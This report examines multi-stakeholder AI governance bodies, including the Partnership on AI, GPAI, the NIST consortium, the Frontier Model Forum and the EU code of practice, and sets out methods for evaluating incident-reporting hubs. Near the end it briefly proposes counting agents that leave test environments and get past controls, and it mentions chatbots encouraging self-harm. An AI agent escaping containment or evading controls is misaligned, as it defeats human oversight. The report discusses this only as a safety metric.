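Multi-stakeholder AI bodies have existed since 2016 and have produced many frameworks, reports and toolkits. Examples of companies changing a product because of these bodies are much harder to find. Nobody seems to have compared members of any of these bodies with non-members, as King and Lenox did for Responsible Care. Most of the evidence comes from the bodies themselves, people who took part and a few who left.

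| Body | Who decides | Who pays | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | A board with equal numbers from companies and nonprofits | Companies and foundations | Active |
| Global Partnership on AI | Member governments | Member governments | Part of the OECD since 2024 |
| NIST AI Consortium | NIST | The US government; members supply experts, data and models | Renamed in May with a wider mandate |
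| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Member companies | Active |
| EU code of practice | Expert chairs wrote it; the European Commission approved it | The Commission | Applies to companies that signed |
| International network of AI safety institutes | Member governments | Member governments | Active under a new name |
| ASEAN AI Safety Network | Member governments | Member governments | At an early stage |

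Only the Partnership on AI clearly counts as a multi-stakeholder body in the strict sense. In the others, governments or companies make the decisions, and everyone else either advises or does not take part.

### Who runs and pays for the Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016 to work out good practice for AI with academics and civil society groups. By July 2026, it counted more than 150 partners. Its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) names OpenAI, Meta, the BBC, UNICEF, the American Civil Liberties Union and South Korea's AI safety institute among its partners, but not Anthropic or Nvidia.

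Partnership on AI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofits, according to its *Transparency and Governance*, so if everyone votes, neither side has a majority on its own. The directors approve the overall strategy and admit new partners, but they don't decide what each project recommends. This limit on the directors is meant to stop a founding company from blocking a report that would hurt its profits. But the Partnership has no power to bind its partners, so a company can ignore the report once it is published.

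Companies that join make an annual contribution, which they cannot earmark for a particular project, while nonprofits pay nothing. The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* show that the Partnership took in $17.7 million in 2017 and 2018, much of it from its founders, and spent only $3.8 million. It then spent more than it received in each of the next five years, by $7.3 million in total, before returning to a small surplus in 2024, when it spent $8.4 million. Accounting may explain some of this pattern, because American nonprofits often record a multi-year grant in the year a donor promises it.

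A hub that receives a large sum at the start is more independent, because it can keep paying its staff if an unhappy funder leaves. At the end of 2023, the Partnership's net assets equalled about ten months of spending. Companies provided 53% of its revenue in 2025 and foundations provided the rest, so it would survive losing one company but would struggle if all of them left.

### Access Now's resignation

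In October 2020 Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI after about a year as a partner. In its letter, Access Now wrote that it had joined hoping to affect how companies behave, but had not found that the Partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also saw civil society's role shrinking. The partners disagreed so deeply that the documents they produced were of little use to a group that wanted to ban some technologies outright, including facial recognition for mass surveillance.

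Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) that changing an industry takes time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. Lyons said members had already made some "incremental choices" because of the Partnership. One example was Facebook's and Microsoft's part in a competition to detect deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings made with AI). The other was the Partnership's work on fairness and transparency, though Lyons would not name the companies involved.

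The plea for more time was reasonable in 2020, but the examples were weak. The deepfake competition usefully showed that the winning program classified only about 65% of unfamiliar videos correctly. But taking part in a competition is a much smaller step than changing a product, and nobody can check an improvement at an unnamed company.

The dispute over facial recognition shows how hard it is to judge such a body from outside. The Partnership had taken positions before, such as opposing the use of algorithms to assess defendants awaiting trial. It published educational material on facial recognition but took no side. Lyons said it decided case by case where it could have the most effect. But Amazon and Microsoft, two of its founders, were among the best-known vendors of the technology, and outsiders could not tell whether the Partnership stayed neutral for the reason Lyons gave or because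 it feared losing them.

In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, both companies temporarily stopped selling facial recognition to American police. The protests and years of campaigning by groups that wanted a ban are a much more likely cause than anything the Partnership published.

Access Now's complaint stemmed partly from a mismatch between its aims and the body's methods. A group that wants a product banned will rarely achieve that through a body that seeks agreement with the product's sellers, and it may do better to campaign. The American Civil Liberties Union also fought for bans but stayed on as a partner. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation were partners in 2020 but are not among those named for 2025. Their absence may have unrelated causes, such as a shortage of staff to attend meetings.

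### The synthetic media framework

The Partnership's best-documented attempt to change conduct since then is its 2023 framework for synthetic media, meaning images, video and sound AI has generated or altered. Under the framework, companies that build the tools are expected to make their output traceable, creators to disclose what is synthetic, and publishers and platforms to label synthetic material they confidently detect. More than 100 people and organisations commented on the text. *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* compares the framework to a constitution rather than a set of laws and makes clear that the Partnership won't audit or certify anyone.

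Supporters instead agreed to describe how they apply the framework. All 18 have submitted a case study, according to Partnership on AI's *From Deepfakes to Disclosure*. Partnership on AI says in its *Annual report 24* (2025) that it "fostered changes in industry practice", and points to the cases from Adobe, OpenAI and the BBC.

The cases are better evidence than Lyons had in 2020, because they name the organisations and describe actual products. But each supporter chose and wrote its own case, and few companies would volunteer an example of ignoring the framework. Supporters also faced other pressures to label AI images. Adobe, Microsoft and others had been developing a technical standard for tracing images since 2020, the White House obtained promises on labelling in July 2023, and the EU's AI Act requires labels. If supporters do label more AI images than they used to, it is unclear how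 much of the increase, if any, is due to the framework.

*Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025) draws on 23 hour-long interviews, 13 with people from organisations that took part in the framework or the deepfake competition and 10 with policymakers who had not. Many interviewees thought voluntary guidance was useful preparation for a law, because it can appear sooner and test ideas that legislators later adopt, but they did not think it could replace one. One interviewee from industry said voluntary commitments were "not effective at motivating action of any kind", though they reveal what the companies that sign them want. One from civil society thought the Partnership had a financial interest in keeping Facebook happy but kept "just enough distance".

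Leibowicz works for the Partnership and led both projects, so this is not an independent evaluation. The connection probably made the interviews franker, and it makes the critical remarks more persuasive than the favourable ones. People who thought the exercise pointless were unlikely to be in the sample, since 13 of the 23 came from organisations that had chosen to take part. The interviews also record opinions about the framework, so they can't show whether anyone labelled more images.

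In a bad sign for new hubs, a civil society participant had noticed that technology companies were less willing to make rules with outsiders than before ChatGPT, partly because governments were now threatening to regulate. The participants also thought that trust came from early and continuing conversations, for which they now had less time. A hub that starts during a crisis, as most of the 2026 proposals did, has not had years to build that trust.

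The Partnership's effects on documents and institutions are easier to trace. It started the AI Incident Database, which now belongs to a separate organisation. It also contributed to the EU's code of practice, and a NIST report cites the Partnership's study of how developers document their models.

In July 2026, the Partnership announced a Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations will record what they are doing to make AI trustworthy, and an annual report based on those records. The public will get access to the hub in spring 2027. The Partnership's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said that the field has plenty of principles but that "what it lacks is proof". This criticism is fair, and it also applies to the Partnership's own first ten years. Unless somebody checks the entries, the hub will mostly collect more self-reports from organisations.

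### Why the Global Partnership on AI merged into the OECD

The similarly named Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) was an intergovernmental body that also included experts. Canada and France wanted an AI counterpart to the panel that assesses climate science for governments. The United States stayed out at first and then joined as a founding member in 2020, partly to shape the body and to build a coalition that would isolate China, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024). GPAI started with 15 members and had 29 four years later.

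The structure of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) gave most of the control to two of its members, Canada and France. Centres in Montreal and Paris ran its working groups, where experts from different sectors worked on subjects such as data governance and the future of work. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that was already working on AI policy, housed the secretariat but had no clear way to contribute. Other governments felt that GPAI belonged to its founders and took less interest in it.

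The structure also made it hard to raise money, because governments find it nearly impossible to pay another government's research centre. To attract members, the founders had let them expect contributions to be small, voluntary or in kind. GPAI could not predict its income, and staff kept leaving. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. That seems about right, since the Partnership on AI, which does broadly similar work, has spent between $7 million and $8.5 million a year since 2019.

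Brookings considers an unclear mission GPAI's most basic problem. The experts believed their job was to recommend policy, but the United States and some large European countries had insisted from the start that officials would make policy and that GPAI should supply practical tools for carrying it out. The experts grew frustrated and produced few useful results. The OECD's own expert group wrote a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a method for tracking incidents, and people who wanted to get something done went there instead.

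A hub could prevent this misunderstanding by stating in its charter whether anyone has to respond to its experts' recommendations, and by when. GPAI's experts might still have disliked the terms, but they would have known them before giving up their time.

The merger, in July 2024, was meant to cut costs and duplication by combining two secretariats that the OECD had been running, Science|Business reported. The publication described the result as "just another programme at the OECD", although countries outside the OECD can take part in its decisions. Under the plan published by the OECD (2024), all members have equal standing and can settle their working methods by consensus, which ends the founders' special position. The merged body had 44 members, and Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, according to the OECD.

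People outside government now have a more formal place in GPAI. Its Council, which sets GPAI's general direction, brings ministers together with senior representatives of business, civil society, trade unions and technical experts (OECD, *About our work, partnerships and governance*). The Council most recently met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 (OECD, *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India*, 2026). The non-government representatives can speak to ministers directly, which most hubs can't offer. But they represent whole sectors, and a person harmed by a chatbot can't bring a case to the Council.

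The merger has probably solved the budget problem, because the OECD collects regular dues. GPAI's achievements are less clear. Brookings calls the near doubling of its membership its most demonstrable success, and persuading India, Brazil and Senegal to join a body with the United States was a diplomatic achievement. But a larger membership does not show that GPAI's work changed what any government or company did, and there seems to be no independent evaluation of whether it did.

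### The NIST consortium under two presidents

The American consortium shows how a change of government can alter a hub that the government owns. NIST announced it in November 2023, under President Biden, as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. The first members, which NIST listed in February 2024, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face, METR, a trade union institute, the New York Public Library and the states of California and Kansas. The Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum also joined, and more than 280 organisations eventually took part.

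This membership is about as broad as any hub could realistically have. But NIST selects the members, signs a research agreement with each of them, and sets the subjects. The members therefore advise and do research but don't share in the main decisions.

In 2024 NIST published a guide to the risks of generative AI, draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models and a report on synthetic content. Little about the consortium's meetings and results is public, so it is hard to tell how much it contributed. The guidance was voluntary, and a policymaker told Leibowicz that companies love NIST and "send them Valentine's Day cards" because nobody enforces what it writes. No published evaluation shows how many companies followed the guidance.

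In March 2025, two months after President Trump took office, Wired reported that a new agreement for consortium members had dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and added a request for work on reducing "ideological bias". The AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025. NIST also renamed the consortium on 29 May 2026, which FedScoop described as continuing the administration's shift in approach.

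The NIST AI Consortium's new mandate is wider. NIST wants it to help build a system for evaluating AI, to invest in science that uses AI, and to promote American AI products. One of its six groups works with IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, on making language models reliable enough for intelligence analysis. A privacy group that joined in 2024 to make AI safer may not have expected to help with intelligence work.

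Much of the technical work continued after the change. The other groups deal with testing, measurement, risk assessment and documentation, and NIST is restarting the old group on chemical and biological security. Synthetic content had one of the original five groups but no longer has its own. Work that both parties consider technical can apparently continue in a hub inside government, but anything that sounds political may last only until the next election.

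The members had little say in this, since those who wanted to stay had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. Under the amended agreement, they may describe their role publicly only in a paragraph written by NIST, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, and they must send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. Rules like these serve a legitimate purpose by stopping companies from advertising that NIST has endorsed their products. But they would also make it risky for a member to publish a letter like Access Now's, at least before leaving, and outsiders would lose one of their few sources of criticism.

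The consortium may also have little part in the decisions that matter most. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models the public never saw, and that developers often removed safeguards so CAISI could look for dangerous abilities. Such tests could well lead a developer to delay or change a release. But each involves only CAISI and one company, and consortium membership gives a university or consumer group no right to see the results.

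NIST expected the consortium's work to resume "in earnest" in August 2026, so the new version has almost no track record yet. A president can redirect a programme that exists only because an agency decided to create it, so a law that fixed the consortium's purpose and gave members a vote on changes would make it more stable.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a useful comparison because it has no outside members to satisfy. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members fund its work on safety research and common practice for the most capable models. They and several foundations also set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside researchers.

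The Frontier Model Forum's publications are more technical than the Partnership on AI's, covering subjects such as how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Members can discuss such tests in detail without worrying about giving the public instructions for making one. Their information-sharing agreement of March 2025 also gives them a private channel that the Partnership does not have.

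The Forum's most likely effect on companies' conduct is the spread of frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published one by the end of 2023, soon after the Forum began, and the Forum's reports have since compared and explained these frameworks. But at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, several of them outside the Forum, promised governments to write such frameworks. The Forum may have improved the contents, but the summit's February 2025 deadline probably did more to get the frameworks written.

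Outsiders can't tell how well the private channel works. An early warning from Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI about agents breaking into outside systems might have led the others to check their own tests sooner, but whether any of them sent one through the channel is confidential. There also seems to be no independent evaluation of the Forum. The plans for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI suggest that three of the Forum's founders don't consider it enough by itself.

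Bodies that admit only companies exclude the people most likely to ask unwelcome questions. The Partnership on AI also admitted civil society groups, so Access Now could at least see what was missing there and resign over it.

### Drafting the EU's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the only case here in which the talks were backed by a law from the start. The AI Act requires developers of these models to document them, respect copyright and, for the most capable ones, assess and reduce serious risks. The code explains in detail how to do this. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act.

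The EU's AI Office began drafting the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in September 2024. More than 1,000 people and organisations took part, including developers, smaller companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. Thirteen independent experts, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired four working groups and wrote the text. Participants could speak at meetings and comment on three drafts, but they had no vote. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

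The 1,000 participants did not have equal influence. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in *Coded for privileged access* (2025) that the large developers had their own workshops with the chairs. They wrote that most other participants could do little at the meetings except vote online for each other's questions. The chairs needed to learn from developers which tests were feasible, but they could have done so in sessions that included a few academics and consumer groups.

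The text suggests that both sides won something. The third draft moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that developers had to assess to an optional list, and several members of the European Parliament protested. Under the final code, developers must always fully assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over any they find. Safety researchers got a rule that outside evaluators should normally test the most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

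About two dozen companies had signed the code by the start of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Groups representing authors, musicians and other copyright holders complained that the code did too little for them. Dozens of large European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the Act.

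The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was a success compared with the American talks on facial recognition, in which the companies lost nothing by refusing every compromise. Developers knew that the AI Act would apply to them with or without a code, so they had a reason to help write one. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, while Meta, which did not sign, has to persuade the AI Office in some other way.

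Limited evidence suggests that the Act affected companies' conduct. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the safety report that its competitors usually publish, then issued one on 20 August, less than three weeks after the Act's duties for general-purpose models began. But models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply, and researchers at rival companies had publicly criticised the omission, so xAI may have been responding to the Act, to the criticism or to both.

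Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months is too short to judge what these powers have achieved. Investigations start with requests for information that may never become public, so at this stage the number of fines is a poor guide to how closely companies follow the code.

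The break-in at Hugging Face happened just before the Commission's powers began and shows a possible limit to them. Under the code, signatories should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models within five days. OpenAI, a signatory, discovered its link to the attack on 20 July 2026, so a report would have been due by 25 July. However, OpenAI could argue that an internal prototype was not yet on the European market. In any case, the Commission could not have fined OpenAI that month.

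### What outsiders can do in the government networks

The international network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU. It has since dropped the word "safety" from its name. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) uses the current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The institutes have tested the same models together, including in different languages, to see whether they get the same results. This joint testing should make the testers more reliable, but it has not been shown to make developers change their models. No independent evaluation of the network seems to exist.

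A researcher can contribute to the network by working with a national institute, commenting on published methods or accepting an invitation to a meeting. Finlay wants to link the institutes with the United Nations' new scientific panel of 40 researchers, which would give academics another way to contribute. Users have no comparable way to take part. Someone who receives a dangerous answer in Swahili can't report it to the network and expect the Kenyan and British institutes to test for it.

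The ASEAN AI Safety Network, which Southeast Asian leaders backed in October 2025, is too new to have a record. It is also a project of governments, so a university or consumer group will mostly have to go through its own country's officials. People in the region largely use models developed by foreign companies, and a single complaint from a smaller country has little influence on those companies. Through the network, governments could collect complaints in their own languages and present them together, which no user could arrange alone.

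## Measuring whether a hub works

A hub can easily count its members, meetings, documents and reports, but these figures only measure activity, and they can all grow while the hub prevents no harm. The number of reports is the most misleading because it can rise for good or bad reasons.

### Why more reports can mean more harm or more candour

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, started a service called Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016 to pass technical details of cyberattacks between companies and government agencies. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, found that AIS shared about 1 million items in 2023 and more than 10 million in 2024. Most of the increase came from one company, which supplied 89% of the items in the public collection. Meanwhile, the number of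 participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 105.

AIS may not have been very useful even when membership and volume were both rising. According to DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022), participants said most items lacked the context they needed to act. CISA also claimed that volume had grown by more than 162% but could not validate the figure.

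Incident reports are even harder to interpret because, as with pilots' reports to NASA, a rise may only mean that people are more willing to report. If a hub receives 100 reports in a year when people report 25% of incidents, and 150 the next year when they report 50%, incidents have fallen from 400 to 300 even though reports have risen.

English hospitals filed more than a million reports of patient safety incidents in 2013, and the regulator used reporting rates to help judge how safe each hospital was. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns et al., 2015) found no significant link between a hospital's overall reporting rate and its death rate. Staff reported somewhat more where they felt the hospital encouraged reporting, and somewhat less where they thought it punished people. Howell and colleagues advised against using reporting rates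 to assess safety.

Incident counts also depend on how much people use chatbots. If the 400 incidents came from 100 million conversations and the 300 came from 50 million, incidents per million conversations rose from 4 to 6. For this reason, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimate use and harm separately in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, and they don't classify a trend when the evidence for either is too weak.

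They tried this on conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But three of the 12 each covered many cases, so the estimated number of harms rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. A hub would have reported a sixfold increase if it counted entries, but at least a 5,000-fold increase if it counted harms.

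### Estimating the incidents nobody reported

A hub usually won't know its reporting rate, but can estimate it using a second list of incidents. This method is called capture-recapture because ecologists developed it to count animals by catching, marking, releasing and recatching them.

Suppose the hub lists 120 incidents in a year, a press-based database lists 80, and 24 appear in both. The database has found 24 of the hub's 120 incidents, or 20%. If it has also found 20% of all incidents, its 80 must be a fifth of the total:

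120 × 80 / 24 = 400

The two lists together contain 120 + 80 − 24 = 176 different incidents, which leaves 224 on neither list. The hub's reporting rate is 120 out of 400, or 30%. The estimate of 400 is rough because there are so few matches, and chance alone gives it a 95% range of about 280 to 500.

Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*, used the method to estimate how many people American police killed in 2015. They compared official death records with a list that The Guardian had compiled from news reports. Both sources included 487 of the deaths, 599 were only on The Guardian's list and 36 were only in the official records. The researchers estimated that both sources had missed another 44, for a total of 1,166. The official records had classified fewer than half of the deaths correctly,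 and The Guardian had found 93%.

The calculation assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is as likely as any other incident to be on the second. The table shows what happens when this assumption is wrong and the true total is 400.

| Relationship between the lists | Incidents on both | Estimated total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents on one list are more likely to be on the other | 40 | 240 | Too low |
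| Independent | 24 | 400 | None |
| Incidents on one list are less likely to be on the other | 12 | 800 | Too high |

For AI, the estimate will probably be too low. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that press-based databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies, and a hub's members are likely to be the same companies. Both lists will tend to miss a wrong answer that a small firm's chatbot gives in Swahili. The estimate can also be too high, for example if companies report incidents to the hub confidentially and keep them out of the news.

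To test how much dependence between their two lists could matter, Feldman and colleagues assumed the strongest dependence found between similar lists of killings in other countries. Their estimated total rose only to 1,233 because the two lists already contained most of the deaths. The error would probably be larger for a hub whose lists cover less than half of the incidents.

Referrals between the two lists make the estimate too low. Suppose 8 of the 24 matches are in the press database only because journalists read about them in the hub's own bulletin. Without those 8, the database has 72 incidents, 16 of them also on the hub's list, and the estimate rises to 120 × 72 / 16 = 540. People who used FLARE-AI to send the same report to both lists would create many such matches. The hub should therefore record how each report reached it and ask the database to do the same.

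With a third list, researchers can test whether the other two are independent, but they may still not be able to settle the total number of people. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) used three lists of people in England with serious drug problems, from treatment centres, arrests and probation. The lists named 192,551 people. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly and gave totals ranging from 288,000 to 927,000. Choosing between them depended on knowing how the police and probation services referred people to treatment.

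Staff also have to decide when two records describe the same incident. If they miss 4 of the 24 matches, the estimate rises from 400 to 480. *Under-Reporting of Road Traffic Mortality in Developing Countries* found that the rules for matching records affected the result more than differences in which deaths each source tended to capture. AI incidents have no equivalent of a death certificate to help match records, and *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) gives an entire attack campaign one record, however many victims it had. The method is also of little use for near misses, since the press rarely hears of them.

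### Measures for each task

A hub needs a different measure for each of its tasks, and each measure has a weakness that somebody could exploit.

| Task | Measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Routing flaw reports | Time from report to notice, and from notice to repair | The hub leaves out cases that are still open |
| Learning from incidents | How often a control fails again at members that received a warning about it | Members stop reporting repeat failures |
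| Writing standards | Decisions that users or third parties changed | The hub counts changes of wording |
| Testing models | Share of findings that developers acted on | Testers stick to findings that are cheap to fix |
| Certifying auditors | Auditors' findings against members, and how many hold up when somebody repeats the work | Auditors report trivial faults and miss serious ones |
| Punishing breaches | Share of penalised companies that commit the same breach again | Investigators stop looking |

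*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Handling Times in CPython* (2024) measures repair time from the day developers learned of a flaw to the last code change they made to fix it. A hub should measure until vendors have installed the fix. If six of a hub's ten cases took 10 days and the other four are still open after 100, its average for closed cases is 10 days. Publishing the share repaired within 30 days, which is 60%, would be more honest because it counts the open cases. A hub with deadlines like SAFE's could also publish how often members meet them.

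Some results that look good are no better than chance. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has modelled the order in which a vendor learns of a flaw, users install a fix, the public hears about the flaw and attacks begin. If each possible next step is equally likely, the vendor learns of the flaw before any attack in 75% of cases, so a hub that achieved 75% would only match chance. Users would install the fix before the public heard of the flaw in less than 4% of cases by chance, so 20% would be a good result. This baseline is too easy to beat for AI models that developers host themselves, because one change can protect every customer at once.

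The hub can publish each draft rule, the objections to it and the final text to show how many decisions outsiders changed. Users and third parties should then say which changes mattered to them. If a hub makes 40 decisions in a year and changes none at their request, it is consulting them without giving them influence.

Surveys of members are a weaker substitute. In its latest review, the inspector general asked 135 AIS participants for their views, and 10 responded. Those interviewed found the service useful, but people who had stopped using it had little reason to reply.

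### Designs that can show cause

Repair times could fall after a hub opens because developers' tools have improved. An evaluator therefore has to estimate what would have happened without the hub.

An evaluator who compares members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for Responsible Care, should compare changes instead of levels. If members' average repair time falls from 60 days to 40 while non-members' falls from 50 to 45, the hub's estimated effect is a 15-day reduction. This estimate is right only if both groups would have improved by the same amount without the hub. If non-members also read the hub's public warnings, the comparison will understate the hub's effect.

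Staggered joining deals better with self-selection. If 40 pharmacies apply and the hub has room for only 20 at first, it can choose them by lot, and the other 20 become the comparison group until they join six months later. The hub gets no reports from pharmacies that are still waiting, so the evaluator needs an outside measure, such as asking all 40 pharmacies' chatbots questions that test for a known flaw.

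Suppose 14 of the 20 members have repaired the flaw after a month, compared with 8 of the 20 on the waiting list. With groups this small, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in nine. The same percentages would be convincing with 100 pharmacies in each group. There will never be 100 developers of the most capable models, so such experiments are much better suited to vendors or individual flaw reports.

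Security researchers have run similar experiments on warnings about flaws. For *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021), researchers warned some operators of vulnerable systems by email and others by letter, and left a third group unwarned. They watched for repairs for a month and then emailed every operator whose system was still vulnerable. According to *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020), such studies usually find that people who are warned fix flaws more often than those who aren't.

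Delaying a warning is hard to justify when someone could be hurt. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) defends a delay by arguing that the risks were minor and temporary, and that no other study design could have produced the same knowledge. A hub could not use this defense for a chatbot that recommends overdoses. It can instead warn everyone immediately and choose at random who also gets a phone call or an engineer's help.

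The same study raises the problem of spillover, because companies that received a warning could have alerted their business partners in the other group. In a hub, one pharmacy's complaint might lead the developer to fix the model for everyone. Organizations on the waiting list would then improve as fast as the members, and comparing the two groups would show no benefit even though the hub had worked. The evaluator can reduce this problem by choosing flaws that each vendor has to fix for itself, such as an incorrect filter setting.

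An evaluator can test a hub by sending it realistic, unlabelled reports of flaws for which the right response is already known. They could send 50 over a year and count how many reach someone who can repair the flaw. If 40 do, the success rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. Labelled practice reports only check that contacts respond, and staff who know about a test may try harder. Sending the same report from a professor and from a customer, or in English and in Swahili, would show whether the sender or language affects how the hub handles it.

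Nobody seems to have tested an AI reporting system with planted reports. The closest example is Longpre and colleagues' trial of FLARE-AI with known flaws, but it tested the form, not the recipients. Planted reports should describe flaws that the developer has already fixed, and someone senior has to be able to stop the exercise before the hub issues a false public warning. Such tests can't show whether real victims know that the hub exists.

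### Rare catastrophes

As with the Bangladesh Accord, a few years without a catastrophe are very weak evidence that a hub works. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 5% a year without a hub, and a good hub halves it. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is then 77% without the hub and 88% with it. After five such years, someone who initially thought the hub was equally likely to halve the risk or do nothing should raise their estimate of the chance that it works from 50% to 53%.

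If we assume nothing about the starting risk, five years without an incident can't rule out an annual risk of 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the risk was below 2.5% a year would take 119 years without an incident, and the technology would have to stay the same throughout.

For the same reason, one catastrophe doesn't prove that a hub has failed. Even the good hub in this example has a 12% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years. Wei and Heim cite normal accident theory, which holds that severe accidents in complex systems are inevitable over time. After a catastrophe, the evaluator should ask whether the hub had relevant reports and what its staff did with them.

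Between disasters, the best evidence of whether a hub works is how often events that could lead to another disaster occur. An evaluator could count how often agents leave their test environments, how many further controls they get past and how long people take to notice. If the number that get past two controls falls from 30 a year to 10 while testing stays constant and logs are complete, that is real progress. These counts don't cover a catastrophe that begins another way, such as a person using a model to design a weapon.

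### When to reform or close a hub, and who should decide

The founders should write into the charter the conditions under which a hub must reform or close, before anyone's job or reputation depends on it. A hub might have to produce a reform plan if fewer than 80% of planted reports reached the right person, if one member supplied more than half of its reports, or if its user representatives resigned together. AIS would have met the second condition in 2024.

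Closing a hub requires stronger evidence, because a small study that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one. The evidence should rule out a benefit large enough to justify the cost. AIS costs about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of its 105 participants, though some of them pass the information on to others. In September 2025, the inspector general recommended that CISA weigh the costs and benefits of keeping it. That comparison requires cost records, but The Record reported that an earlier review had found information about AIS's funding missing.

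A fall in reports should prompt a review but never close the hub automatically, because members that disliked the hub could then shut it down by not reporting. Evaluators should also judge each task separately, because a hub that writes useless standards may still be good at forwarding flaw reports. A hub that fails because it has three staff to handle 1,000 reports a month probably needs more money rather than closure. If a hub closes, another body has to take over its open cases, and the hub must return or destroy its confidential records.

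An expiry date can force a decision, but only if the evidence arrives first. The 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information was set to expire after ten years, which Computer Weekly describes as a chance to revisit and revise it. The law also required inspectors general to review the sharing every two years. The last of these reviews, Commerce Department OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), came out on 18 December 2025, eleven weeks after the law first expired. The law lapsed because of a government shutdown, which had nothing to do with whether it worked. A hub's charter should require the evaluation at least six months before the expiry date.

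An inspector general or a national audit office is probably the best choice to commission the evaluation of a hub created by law. For a voluntary hub, the board members from outside the industry could choose the evaluator and pay from money that the charter sets aside each year. Neither the hub's director nor the companies that pay most of its fees should commission the evaluation. A regulator isn't ideal either, since Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes avoid seeking reports that could reflect badly on them. The evaluator would need access to confidential reports and the right to publish its conclusions without the hub's approval.

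Independence doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the results. The inspector general reported that AIS's information was of poor quality for 2017 and 2018, and again for 2019 and 2020. In 2025, CISA still had not fully carried out an earlier recommendation to recruit and keep more participants. A charter should require the board to answer each recommendation publicly within, say, 90 days and name the person responsible for carrying it out.
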